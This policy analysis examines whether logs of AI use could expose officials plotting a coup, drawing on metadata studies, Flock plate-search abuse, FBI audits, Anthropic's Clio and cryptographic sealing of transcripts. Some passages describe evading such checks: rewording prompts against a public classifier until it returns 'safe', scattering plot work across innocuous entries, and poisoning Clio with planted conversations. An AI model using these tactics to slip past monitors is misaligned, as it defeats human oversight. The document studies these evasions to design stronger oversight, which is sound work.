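Requiring seven suspicious entries works very well if false alarms are random. An innocent user would have one suspicious entry on average, and only about 7 in 100,000 would reach seven, while each plotter would have about nine. This is the best case for looking at patterns, because weak evidence from many entries adds up to strong evidence about a person.

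But grouping removes only random false alarms, and false alarms are unlikely to be random. An emergency planner does similar lawful work every week, so if one of their entries resembles a plot, the rest probably will too. If 100 such planners cause all the false alarms, reviewers will flag all 100 along with the two plotters.

The bound applies to whole histories as well as to single entries. Histories contain more information, so the distance between the histories of lawful and unlawful users can be larger than the distance between their single entries, but it is still zero if a plotter's history matches a planner's. Grouping entries by project could help when a plot involves several accounts, but the plotters would probably choose the project's name and which entries to file under it.

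### How well do companies detect insiders?

Companies already search staff records for patterns that suggest theft or sabotage. Researchers often test their methods on a public dataset called CERT r4.2. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), it contains about 32.8 million activities by 1,000 employees, including 7,316 abnormal ones that experts added by hand for 70 of the employees. The abnormal activities make up only 0.02% of the total but involve 7% of the employees, so grouping activities by person makes the search much easier.

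*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) used part of this dataset, with one record for each employee on each day. Of the 76,622 records, 966 (1.26%) were malicious. The researchers cut false alarms from about 80 a day to about 6 by requiring supporting evidence before raising an alert, but that is still more than 2,000 false alarms a year. A simpler method raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but detected almost no culprits.

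These methods had an easier task than readers of an AI-use log would. The CERT records include log-ons, website visits and emails, which contain far more information about a person than token counts do. Culprits are also far more common in the dataset than plotters would be in any plausible log.

AI systems can do this work too, but a good overall score can hide many false alarms. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested language models on the records of an invented company. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many culprits a model catches with how often its accusations are right. But in the initial screening, DeepSeek referred three people for further investigation, while Llama referred 41. Llama's false-alarm rate among ordinary activity was 81%, compared with 2% for DeepSeek. Newer models may well do better, but the same bound will still apply if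 they see only metadata.

### What telephone records revealed

Davidson and colleagues expect some misuse to show only over many sessions, and research on telephone records supports the general idea. In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) studied records of who called or texted whom, when and for how long, but not what was said or written. In *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata*, Akpan (2016) reports that 823 volunteers supplied records of about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts.

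One volunteer had a long call with a cardiology group, a brief one with a medical laboratory and several short ones with a pharmacy, and also called a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The researchers correctly inferred that the volunteer had a heart-rhythm disorder. They also correctly identified a rifle owner who had often called a gun shop and a manufacturer's customer service line.

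The inferences depended on whom people called. An earlier report on the same project, *MetaPhone the sensitivity of telephone metadata* (Mutchler, 2014), describes matching phone numbers with public business directories. Many of the businesses had such a narrow purpose that even one call was revealing.

The numbers in phone records can be looked up in a directory to find out who was called, but all 40,000 requests in the specimen entry went to the same model. To reveal as much as phone records do, an AI-use log would have to list the databases, websites and tools the model used. If the log showed that account 0417 had used the model to search the tax records and property holdings of nine judges, a reader would have good reason for concern, even without seeing the prompts.

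The phone study gives little idea of how often such inferences are wrong. The researchers confirmed two of their five main examples and chose not to contact the other three people because the topics were so sensitive. The 2014 report did include one accuracy check, in which the researchers guessed people's religion from the religious organisations they called most and were right for 11 of 15 people. An error rate of about a quarter would be far too high for accusing officials of a coup.

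### Inferring a topic from encrypted traffic

An AI-use log might reveal topics even if it doesn't list databases or tools. When a chatbot sends its answer in small pieces, someone watching the network can see the size and timing of each encrypted piece but cannot read it. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether size and timing were enough to identify a conversation's topic. They asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 phrasings, and mixed these questions with up to 11,716 unrelated ones. They then trained programs to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the traffic.

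In a projection where only one conversation in 10,001 concerned money laundering, an eavesdropper could catch 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models. For eight others, fewer than 3% of alerts would be correct, even if the eavesdropper tried to catch only 5% of the money-laundering conversations.

McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these projections because they extend results from a much more balanced sample. At the projected odds, if a test caught a fifth of the target conversations and had a 0.002% false-alarm rate, half of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms. Yet the same test would usually produce no false alarms in a sample of 11,716 ordinary questions. The study is strong evidence that traffic can reveal topics, but weaker evidence that an eavesdropper could reliably find very rare conversations.

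*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested broader categories. Its program used the traffic of a model's response to choose among six categories, such as summarising or writing code, and was right 67% of the time, compared with 17% by guessing. For teams of AI agents, it identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing about 85% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

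In these laboratory tests, the program always chose from a fixed list and was given the start and end of each interaction. Its accuracy in identifying the agents' tasks fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained it on teams organised one way and tested it on teams organised another way. A plotter might therefore partly hide a task by reorganising the work.

The study also suggests that the specimen entry would reveal little about its topic. Total response volume, the closest equivalent to a token count, identified the category only 37% of the time. Most of the useful information came from the size and timing of the separate pieces, and the specimen entry merges four hours of them into one total.

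### A topic is not a purpose

Even a perfect guess about the topic would not show whether the use was legitimate. People who ask whether money laundering is legal include students, journalists, bank staff and money launderers. McDonald and Bar Or's programs learned to recognise that question but had no information about why anyone asked it. In the phone study, the calls showed that someone probably owned a rifle, but not whether they used it for sport or planned to hurt anyone.

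The decrees in our example concern emergency powers, court procedure and the constitution. A lawful emergency plan would cover the same subjects, and so might an opposition lawyer's study of how to prevent a coup.

A topic can still be a reason to investigate. Suppose a log showed that the president's office had used a model with safeguards off mostly for work on election law, starting the week after a poor poll. A legislator could reasonably ask to see the work, and would know from the entries which files to request. The entries would not prove a plot, because a government may also study election law to reform it.

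### The privacy cost of more detail

The details that help readers recognise a plot also reveal more about everyone else in the log. Verhelst and colleagues reject the argument, often made by governments, that collecting metadata is less intrusive than reading messages. They cite studies that identified the owners of anonymous credit cards from the time, place and price range of their purchases. They add that the boundary between data and metadata is unclear. An internet address is metadata to an email program but data to the equipment that routes the message. In an AI-use log, a list of the databases a model searched would count as metadata but could reveal nearly as much as the prompts.

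Removing names from a log offers users limited protection. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) notes that people who use privacy tools such as Tor may still reveal which websites they visit through their traffic patterns. A reader of an AI-use log could likewise learn who used an account listed only as 0417 by comparing its active days with an official's public diary.

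A more detailed log, such as one that listed the records a model had searched, could also expose people who never used the model. Telephone records pose a similar risk. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) describes a US rule that let analysts examine the records of anyone within two calls of a suspect. The researchers estimated that this could expose about 25,000 people for each suspect.

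Foreign governments could also read a public log. If military use of a model rose sharply before a raid, the target might work out that something was coming. Publishing entries a few months late would reduce this danger, but the entries, like delayed notices to targets, could then appear too late to stop a fast coup.

Designers could limit the harm by publishing less detail. The specimen entry does this by combining 40,000 requests, which hides the size and timing of each one. McDonald and Bar Or warn that an eavesdropper could use sizes and timings to find people who discuss political dissent, and OpenAI and Microsoft have added random padding to their models' responses to make this harder. A log with exact figures for every request would reveal some of what the padding is meant to hide.

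Differential privacy is a more formal way to protect individuals, which adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. Akpan gives the example of an average salary published before and after someone resigns. Anyone who knows the number of staff can work out that person's pay from the exact averages, but not if both figures contain enough noise. An AI-use log could publish noisy totals for each ministry in the same way. Readers could still see a large change across a ministry, but the noise would hide one official's afternoon of work, whether or not it was legitimate.

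## What have outsiders caught from access logs in other fields?

Outsiders have used logs of police licence-plate searches to find hundreds of questionable searches, and some of the officers responsible now face criminal charges. The outsiders succeeded mainly when an officer typed an honest reason, searched for the same car hundreds of times, or looked up someone who later checked the log for their own plate. The logs come from Flock Safety, a US company with a national network of roadside cameras. Like the proposed AI-use log, they record who used a powerful system, when and for what stated reason, but not what the system showed the user.

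### What Flock's logs contain

Licence-plate readers photograph every car that passes. Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026) explains that a network of them can reconstruct a car's movements over days or weeks. The company Flock says it has more than 120,000 cameras in 6,000 communities. An officer can search them without a warrant by typing a plate number. Most police customers share their data nationally, so one search can cover thousands of other departments' cameras.

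Every search leaves an entry. Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide from a website that collects these records, describes three kinds of log:

| Log | Whose searches | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation audit | The agency's own officers | Officer's name, plate, reason, case number, time, number of cameras |
| Network audit | Other agencies that searched this agency's cameras | Agency, reason, case number, time, number of cameras, with the officer's name and the plate blanked out |
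| Public portal file | Depends on the agency | User code, date, number of cameras, reason |

Some agencies publish a portal file, but outsiders get most of the detailed logs through public records requests. The network audit helps them because each department whose cameras an officer searches gets its own copy of the log entry. Even if a sheriff in Texas refuses to release his log, a reporter may find his searches in the log of a town in another state.

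The website Have I Been Flocked? combines whatever records agencies release and lets anyone look up a plate. It says agencies generally resist requests for these records, and it quotes Flock's advice that they consider removing plates, reasons and case numbers, and consider whether they can charge a fee.

### Officers who typed an honest reason

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained records of more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. EFF could find these because officers had typed words such as "protest" or "no kings", the name of a series of marches in 2025, into the reason field. Where an officer had typed only "protest", the date of the search often matched a local march.

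A reader can use an honest reason to decide what to ask about, but can't always tell from it that the search was improper. Some of the protest searches concerned threats against the marchers. KUNC's *Frequent immigration-related searches of Denver Flock camera data revealed in logs* (2025) describes more than 1,400 searches of Denver's camera data with reasons such as "immigration" or "ICE", the federal immigration agency. A police spokesperson replied that an officer who typed "ICE" might have been working on a criminal case. Nobody could connect any of the searches to a particular immigration arrest.

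The best-known entry came from Johnson County, Texas, where a sheriff's official searched 83,345 cameras in May 2025 and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". After the news site 404 Media reported it, the sheriff said his deputies had feared for the woman's safety and wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock called the coverage misleading. The entry could have described either a rescue or a criminal investigation.

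EFF settled much of the argument by requesting the incident report and a detective's sworn statement. These showed that deputies had opened a death investigation into the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman, and that the prosecutors said they could not. The log entry and the incident report had the same case number, so EFF knew they concerned the same events. The public key in Cloudflare's system links records in much the same way.

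The man who ran the search wrote a month later that he had been worried about the woman and her children. The documents are strong evidence of what the sheriff's office was investigating, but weaker evidence of why he ran the search.

Thousands of departments had copies of entries like these and apparently did nothing about them. In another analysis, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used "roma" or a slur for Romani people in their search reasons, often without mentioning a crime. It found no sign that any department whose cameras these agencies searched had objected. EFF removed one agency from its list after the agency explained that the word was somebody's name.

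### "Investigation", "TBD" and "LMAO"

Many entries are too vague for a reader to assess. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cites an EFF count of 11.4 million searches over six months, of which more than 14%, or about 1.6 million, listed only "investigation" as the reason. When EFF included similar words such as "suspect" and "query" in a later analysis, the share rose to about 20%.

Local figures can be worse. In Joplin, Missouri, a campaign group found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3% referred to a criminal case, according to *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. International Business Times Australia's *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'* reports that officers entered "TBD" in more than 6,300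 searches. The software required a reason but evidently accepted any text, including jokes and random letters.

An outsider can see when a vague reason breaks a rule, but if many officers break the same rule, the violation doesn't help identify the one who is stalking someone. Milwaukee's police policy required a case number and an investigative purpose for each search. *I Told You So*, an opinion piece in Shepherd Express, cites an ACLU count that Milwaukee officers still entered "investigation" as the reason more than 1,000 times in 2025.

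The number of searches makes review even harder. In *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, van Pelt, who runs Have I Been Flocked, estimates that a small town would have to review about 150,000 searches a week to check everyone who used its cameras. At ten seconds each, this would take 417 hours a week, or more than ten full-time staff. Van Pelt campaigns against Flock, but the estimate is plausible. Reason's *Georgia Has Arrested At Least 20 Officials* (2026) reports nearly 2.5 million searches of San Jose's data in six months, or about 95,000 a week.

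### Drivers who looked up their own plates

People who know which car they are looking for can ignore nearly all of those entries. A Milwaukee police officer was tracking two people, and one of them looked up their own plate on Have I Been Flocked, found the officer's searches and complained to the police. Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (2026) and FOX6 News Milwaukee's *Milwaukee police officer charged in Flock camera misuse case* both report this, and FOX6 bases its account on the charging documents.

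The officer had run 179 searches on someone he was dating and on that person's former partner, and he always gave "investigation" as the reason. The two reports differ on which person he searched for more often. Mandella (2026) reports in *Flock search misuse* that a court sentenced him to probation and a fine in July.

Like the targets of an AI use, the driver had no authorisation record to compare with the log. Only two of the four conditions that help domain owners held: the entry identified the driver, and the searches gave them a reason to complain. The driver made up for the other two by knowing about the relationship, which let them recognise the pattern. One search would have meant little, since police may look up any car that passes near a crime.

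Marci Bakely, who lives in Georgia, used the same website to check a claim by her former boyfriend, the police chief of a nearby town. He kept texting her about where she had been, and eventually told her that he had looked up her car on Flock. He insisted he had done it only once. The log showed that he had searched for her and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m.

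The log did not protect her while the abuse was happening. She told the Post that she could not get the records at the time, and a judge refused her a restraining order in August 2025 for lack of evidence of continuing abuse. State investigators arrested the chief three months later, and he died before a trial.

The log more often confirmed a suspicion than raised one, because most victims already had some other reason for suspicion, such as a text message or a former partner who kept turning up. Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026), a list kept by a civil-liberties law firm, says most cases emerged when victims reported an officer, usually as part of a wider stalking complaint. Internal investigations uncovered only a few.

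### Cars that officers searched for hundreds of times

Reporters found several cases by looking for repeated searches, without knowing anyone involved. FOX 13's *Bond set for Ex-Sarasota officer accused of misusing Flock cameras* says a USA Today reporter noticed that an officer in Sarasota, Florida, had searched for one license plate 355 times, including 121 times in a single day. The Institute for Justice lists similar discoveries by reporters elsewhere in Florida and in Indiana. A vague or false entry in the reason field would not have stopped the reporters, because they did not need to know why the officer ran the searches or who owned the car.

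The police had the same data as outsiders. In Pinellas County, Florida, a question from the media led the sheriff's office to a deputy who had searched for one woman's plate 300 times. The sheriff said his staff audited searches but had not been looking for high numbers of them, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas sheriff acknowledges gaps in Flock-style camera oversight after deputy’s arrest*. He also warned that repeated searches can be innocent, because officers on drug or terrorism cases may check the same car many times.

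The deputy's investigators needed more than the log to tell the difference. They found that the woman was not under investigation and that he had been off duty for 207 of his 381 searches across five databases. He then admitted that he wanted a relationship with her. WPTV's *Vero Beach officer arrested, accused of misusing Flock camera system* describes how police in Vero Beach, Florida, also combined the log with department records and witness interviews.

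Establishing what the deputy had done did not guarantee a conviction. WUSF's *Pinellas deputy faces charges of using Flock cameras to spy on ex-wife* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges over the 300 searches because they thought Florida's statutes did not cover them. In Idaho, the attorney general declined to charge a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car and claimed he was testing the system's reliability.

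### Officers who disguised their searches

A careful officer can make an improper search look ordinary in the log. Investigators in Sumter County, Florida, allege that a detective looked up her husband's former wife using unrelated case numbers and made-up reasons. An internal audit found the searches, according to Ocala Post's *Sumter County sheriff suspends Flock camera system after detective arrested*. A member of the public would have had trouble spotting them, because the case numbers were apparently real and only someone with the files could see that they had nothing to do with the woman.

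SAN's *Milwaukee detective is latest officer charged with misusing Flock cameras* reports that a Milwaukee detective who had helped investigate the officer with 179 searches now faces charges himself. He had searched for one person's plate 17 times, disguising the searches by giving "test" and "training" as reasons. The audit for the earlier case had revealed these searches, but he was suspected only after the victim found a tracking device on their car and made an anonymous call.

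An officer can also use someone else's login. The Institute for Justice lists an Indianapolis officer who allegedly used a colleague's account to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. The colleague could have recognised these searches as unauthorised by checking their own search history.

The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how much misuse a log would reveal. The Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of misusing plate readers. Of these, 46 used Flock, or roughly one in 3,000 of its 140,000 or so active users. One of Flock's investors called the number "infinitesimally small". But it includes only officers who got caught, and they had often searched hundreds of times or typed something revealing. An officer who looked up his ex-wife's car five times under a real burglary case number would probably not be among them.

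### How police and Flock changed the logs

Exposure gave officers a reason to write less in the log. The ACLU points out that nobody would have discovered the Texas search if the official had left out the word "abortion". It also quotes an officer's text message complaining that he had lost access to Flock after someone using a colleague's account typed "immigration" and drew attention. When EFF asked police in Irvine, California, about their use of "roma", a representative suggested that officers could use a case number or a different term. The searches concerned organised thefts, so the new wording might be fairer to Romani people, but outsiders would find it harder to question.

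In late 2025, Flock replaced the free-text field with a list of standard offences, which prevents entries such as "LMAO". EFF objects that officers can hide an improper search behind a respectable category, since the software does not check that the category is true. But the list does force officers to make a specific claim. If an officer picks "stolen vehicle" and nobody has reported the car stolen, an investigator can catch the lie, though a member of the public usually cannot.

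Case numbers have the same limitation. The ACLU notes that an outsider learns nothing from a case number without the case file, and that nobody could realistically request the file for every search in a log.

Around the start of 2026, Flock also told customers that its network logs would no longer include license plates, officers' names or free-text reasons for searches. It said the change would protect investigations and officers' safety. Urban Milwaukee reports that the redactions would have hidden the Milwaukee officer's searches. Reporters still found repeated searches later in 2026, probably because some agencies release their own logs, which still list plates.

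The privacy concern behind the change was real, even if the change also suited Flock. Van Pelt describes entries into which officers had pasted a person's date of birth and telephone number, and even a 157-page report on a murder investigation. He argues that Flock could have prevented most of this by limiting the field's length.

Other changes moved the checking inside police departments. In April 2026, Flock introduced an optional tool that alerts supervisors to suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one car or searches by off-duty officers. About a quarter of agencies had turned it on by August. Flock says a department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the tool flagged their searches. Tampa Bay 28's *Sarasota police arrest raises questions about Flock camera safeguards* reports that Flock plans to require such tools and case codes for all police customers by the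 end of 2026. These tools may catch more misuse than volunteers do, but they depend on supervisors who want to find it, so they would not have helped Bakely, whose former boyfriend ran the department.

Some cities restricted access instead. Denver stopped allowing national searches of its cameras in April 2025. KCUR's *Flock data from Kansas City, Kansas, got searched 1 million times* (2026) says that police in Lee's Summit, Missouri, now require other agencies to sign an agreement before seeing the city's data. According to EFF, its findings also led to state and federal investigations, and several cities cancelled or declined to renew their contracts. A few alarming entries were enough to make residents and councils reconsider who should have access, even though outsiders had not shown that most searches were improper.

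### FBI searches under Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The government also collects the messages Americans send to those foreigners. FBI staff may search the collection for an American only if they can reasonably expect to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The logs of these searches are secret, so Justice Department lawyers audit them.

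The court that supervises this surveillance described one improper search in an April 2022 opinion, which the government released the following year. An FBI analyst had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and said the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to meet the legal standard.

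If the log had been public, an outsider might have found a batch of searches on 19,000 donors suspicious. But the lawyers needed both the analyst's explanation and information about the donors' foreign ties to decide that only eight of the searches were acceptable. Outside readers of Flock's logs rarely had a comparable explanation or background information.

The FBI's records also became more detailed under pressure, while Flock's public records became less detailed. After the court criticised the FBI in 2018 for not documenting the reasons for its searches, it began requiring a written justification before staff could read the results of a search for an American. At first staff could sometimes choose a ready-made justification, but the FBI later required one specific to the case.

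It is easier to demand detailed reasons when the readers are cleared lawyers who can question the people who wrote them. The same detail in a public log could expose a suspect or embarrass a department, which gives officers a reason to be vague. But under the FBI's system, the public has to rely on the Justice Department to examine its own bureau, and on a secret court to publish what it learns.

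### Showing people who opened their records

Estonia lets residents check who has looked up their data. A government portal shows them which public bodies have consulted their entries in several state registers, and a separate health portal lists who has opened their medical records. Someone who sees a lookup they can't explain can ask for the reason or complain to the country's data protection authority, which has fined police officers and health workers for looking people up out of curiosity.

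Patients are good at spotting illegitimate entries in their access logs because they know which doctors are treating them. If a dentist in a city they have never visited opens their file, they can see at once that the entry needs explaining. Each patient also has only a short list to check. People are less able to judge lookups for a tax inquiry or a police investigation, because officials may properly conduct these without telling them, and the authorities can withhold some of those lookups.

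The actress Farrah Fawcett recognised a leak without seeing a log. The Los Angeles Times reported that she told almost nobody when her cancer returned in 2007, yet the National Enquirer soon published the news. She concluded that someone at her hospital, UCLA Medical Center, had sold it, and asked the hospital to investigate. The hospital's log showed that one employee had opened her file more often than her own doctors.

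### What an AI-use log would lack

The table compares the main cases. In the Flock cases, the logs identify the person affected only by licence plate, and readers could see the plate only in less redacted logs.

| Case | Does the entry identify the person affected? | Does it give a reason? | Who noticed? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas abortion search | By plate | Yes, an honest one | Reporters | Official inquiries and new search filters |
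| Protest searches | Often by plate | Often just "protest" | EFF | Publicity and pressure on cities to end contracts |
| Milwaukee officer | By plate | Only "investigation" | A person he searched for | Probation and a fine |
| Sarasota officer | By plate | Not reported | A reporter who saw the repetition | Dismissal and criminal charges |
| Sumter County detective | By plate | Yes, allegedly false | Internal auditors | Dismissal and criminal charges |
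| FBI search for donors | Yes, to cleared reviewers | Yes, but too broad | Justice Department lawyers | A critical court opinion |
| Estonian record lookups | Yes, to that person | Varies by register | The person affected | An explanation, a complaint or sometimes a fine |

The specimen AI entry has no identifier comparable to a licence plate, so the judges on the removal list could not look themselves up, and a reporter could not see that the official kept returning to them.

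Counts of repeated requests might be easier to publish than names. The reporter in Sarasota needed to know only that an officer had searched for the same plate 355 times, not who owned it. An AI-use log could state how many of an account's requests concerned the same person without naming that person. As with notices to targets, the provider's software would have to pick out the names. A high number could have an innocent explanation, but it would be a better reason to ask questions than a token count.

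The stated purposes would probably become less informative over time, as the reasons in Flock's logs did. "Continuity planning" is already about as uninformative as "investigation". Officials would learn which phrases attract reporters, and honest officials would have as much reason as plotters to avoid them. A list of approved purposes would make entries more uniform but not more truthful.

Outsiders could do better at finding out who has access. Reporters in Arizona compared four years of Flock logs with government records and found more than 110,000 searches by agencies that had no paid contract with the company. The Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona police access Flock's national database for free, and with no contract* also reports that Phoenix police kept searching for months after their agreement expired. The reporters did not have to judge the purpose of any search. If an AI-use log showed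 a president's office using an unreleased model that no public contract mentioned, a reporter could discover this by comparing the log with the contracts.

People planning to seize a government would be more careful than the people in most of these cases, because they would have more to lose and more time to prepare. Many of the officers knew that Flock recorded their searches and still typed something revealing or searched for the same car all night. They were often acting on jealousy, and perhaps assumed that nobody would read the log. Outsiders' best chance of catching a plot this way might be a junior employee who had not heard the plan and typed an honest reason, but a plot that used AI in place of staff would have fewer such employees.

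## Can the contents be judged without being published?

A program or a small panel can read the prompts and outputs behind a log entry and release only a summary or a verdict. Unlike metadata, this could show whether a model was used to draft emergency decrees or a flood plan. But current methods miss rare cases, make frequent mistakes or rely on the suspect's cooperation, and someone still has to decide what counts as an illegitimate purpose.

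| Method | What goes in | Who sees the contents | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A large sample of conversations | AI models, and a few staff in safety investigations | Descriptions of groups of similar conversations | Misses a single rare plot |
| Classifier's verdict | Each prompt and response | A program | A label in the log entry | Frequent errors, and plotters can practise against it |
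| Sealed contents | The full transcript | Nobody, until a court or panel opens it | A hash at once, the text later | Someone needs grounds to open it |
| Review in secure hardware | The full transcript and some questions | An agreed program | True, false, unsure or error | The suspect can plant misleading text |

### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use its Claude models without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

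1. An AI model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as the topic, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations on similar topics and drops any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
3. A second model writes a title and short description for each remaining group.
4. Another model removes descriptions that still contain private information.

In a test on 19,476 invented transcripts, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost would not stop a provider from summarising every conversation.

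A similar program could replace "continuity planning" in the specimen entry with its own description, such as "drafts decrees on election dates and the removal of judges". But Clio's privacy rules would block its publication, because they discard groups that come from only a few accounts and treat facts about a small organisation as private. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot determine what a user intended.

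For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. That makes a lone plotter easier to find, but only for people inside the company.

Outsiders have since used the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied their own questions using about 250,000 conversations. They saw only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each.

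The answers depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if asked to, and may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If a reviewer asked how each conversation might help someone seize power, Claude would probably find something even in the flood plan. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Mistakes are also hard to catch, because nobody reads the conversations behind the labels.

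The pilot left out business customers and anyone who reached Claude through their own software, so it would probably have missed a president's office. Clio's safety investigations cover some of that traffic, but they exclude trusted organisations whose contracts forbid keeping the contents.

A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published summaries and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack in which planted conversations made a local copy of Clio leak details of invented medical chats. Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. *Urania* (2025) uses differential privacy, the method of adding noise described earlier, to formally guarantee a limit on how much any one person's conversations can change the summary. That limit would also tend to hide a lone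 plotter.

### A verdict in the log entry

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". A log could record the category a classifier assigns to each use, which would give readers information that the metadata lacks. Readers would also need to know that the named classifier had run on the logged contents.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves a particular classifier ran on a particular prompt and response. The classifier runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that can sign a statement of which code it ran. The statement includes a hash of the prompt and response. When the researchers altered the classifier's code, the signed statement or the response, the checks caught the change every time. The system made users wait about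 a third longer.

The proof does not show whether the verdict was right. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a freely available classifier, on a public set of chatbot conversations. It flagged 54% of the unsafe conversations, and 41% of those it flagged were safe. Newer classifiers may do much better, but plots are so rare that most alerts would still be false unless the error rate was tiny.

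The method also requires the classifier's code to be public. A plotter could run a private copy and reword the prompts until it returned "safe". Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but then the public could not check what it flagged, and a government could order one that ignored the government's own emergency planning. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as proof of safety.

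Classifiers can be unreliable even on common kinds of misuse. In 2024, Anthropic's own safety classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group that Clio had labelled as unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged people asking for help with job applications and Dungeons & Dragons players working out their characters' fighting strength. Anthropic could correct these errors by studying real examples, but it would have no real examples of a power grab to study.

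### Sealing the specimen entry

Another option is to keep the full transcript secret but make sure that nobody can change it before an investigator reads it. The specimen entry already has a field for this, the hash 9f3c…e1a7. The process would work as follows:

1. On 9 March, the provider's software puts all 40,000 prompts and outputs into one file, *m*, in order.
2. It generates a long random number, *r*, and calculates the hash of the two joined together, H(*r* ‖ *m*). The result, 9f3c…e1a7, goes into the public log.
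3. The software encrypts *m* and *r* and stores them. It splits the key among five holders so that any three can decrypt the file together.
4. Months later, a court orders the file opened, and three holders supply their parts of the key.
5. The court's expert calculates H(*r* ‖ *m*) from the decrypted file. If the result is 9f3c…e1a7, this is the text behind the log entry. If someone has turned "remove the judges" into "consult the judges", the result will be different.

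Without the random number, a journalist could hash likely questions and look for a match. Hashed names are easy to uncover this way. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) also combines a message with random data to make a commitment, the kind of sealed record that judges would post in the surveillance system described earlier.

A court might need only a few of the 40,000 exchanges. The software could hash each exchange separately, with its own random number, then hash the results in pairs until one hash remained. To prove that one exchange belonged to the entry while keeping the others secret, the holders would reveal that exchange, its random number and at most 16 hashes, because 16 rounds of pairing are enough to combine 40,000 items.

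A matching hash shows that someone sealed this text on 9 March, but it does not show that the model wrote it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) acknowledges the same gap in its own method for checking AI outputs. If the official controlled the hashing software, they could seal an invented flood plan. The provider should therefore calculate the hash, or a trusted execution environment should do so as the model runs, as in the system Jin and colleagues built. This protects against forgery by a customer, but a chief executive misusing the company's own model might control the provider's software too.

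The transcript must also be kept, because the hash cannot replace it. A law could make failure to produce a sealed file an offence in itself, so that anyone who withheld the file to hide the purpose of a use would at least have committed a procedural breach.

### Who could order the opening, and on what evidence?

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes providers opening their commitments to a regulator. In a power grab, the regulator may answer to the suspect, so it would be safer to divide the decision to open them among several institutions. The key could be split into five parts, held by a court, each of the two largest parties in the legislature, an audit office and the provider.

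If any three of the five holders can open the file, a plotter would have to control three of them to keep it closed, but three holders acting together could also leak a lawful secret. If two were enough to open it, the plotter would have to control four, but any two could leak the secret.

The holders would also need a standard of evidence for opening a file. A US judge can issue a search warrant only if there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime. The specimen entry would not meet that standard by itself, because a lawful planner could have produced it. Investigators could never open the file if they needed grounds for suspicion first and could find those grounds only in the contents.

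Some evidence from outside an entry's contents could justify opening it. A missing second approval is a clear reason, and so is an account holder's denial that they made the requests. An employee's sworn statement could be enough if it described the project. A classifier's result is weaker evidence because of its error rate, but it might justify a confidential review by one cleared person. A lower standard for government accounts would be reasonable, since officials using public systems have less claim to privacy than private citizens, but the people named in their files would still need protection.

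Random openings need no suspicion at all. Suppose a panel opens 1% of entries, chosen by a public lottery that the government cannot influence. If a plot leaves *k* entries, the chance that the panel opens at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ.

If the panel reads a random 1% of entries, which is 100 in a log of 10,000 privileged uses, it has a 1% chance of opening any single entry. But a plotter who spreads 2 billion tokens over 200 ordinary-looking entries to avoid attention faces an 87% chance that the panel will open at least one. The panel could still see nothing wrong with that fragment of the plot.

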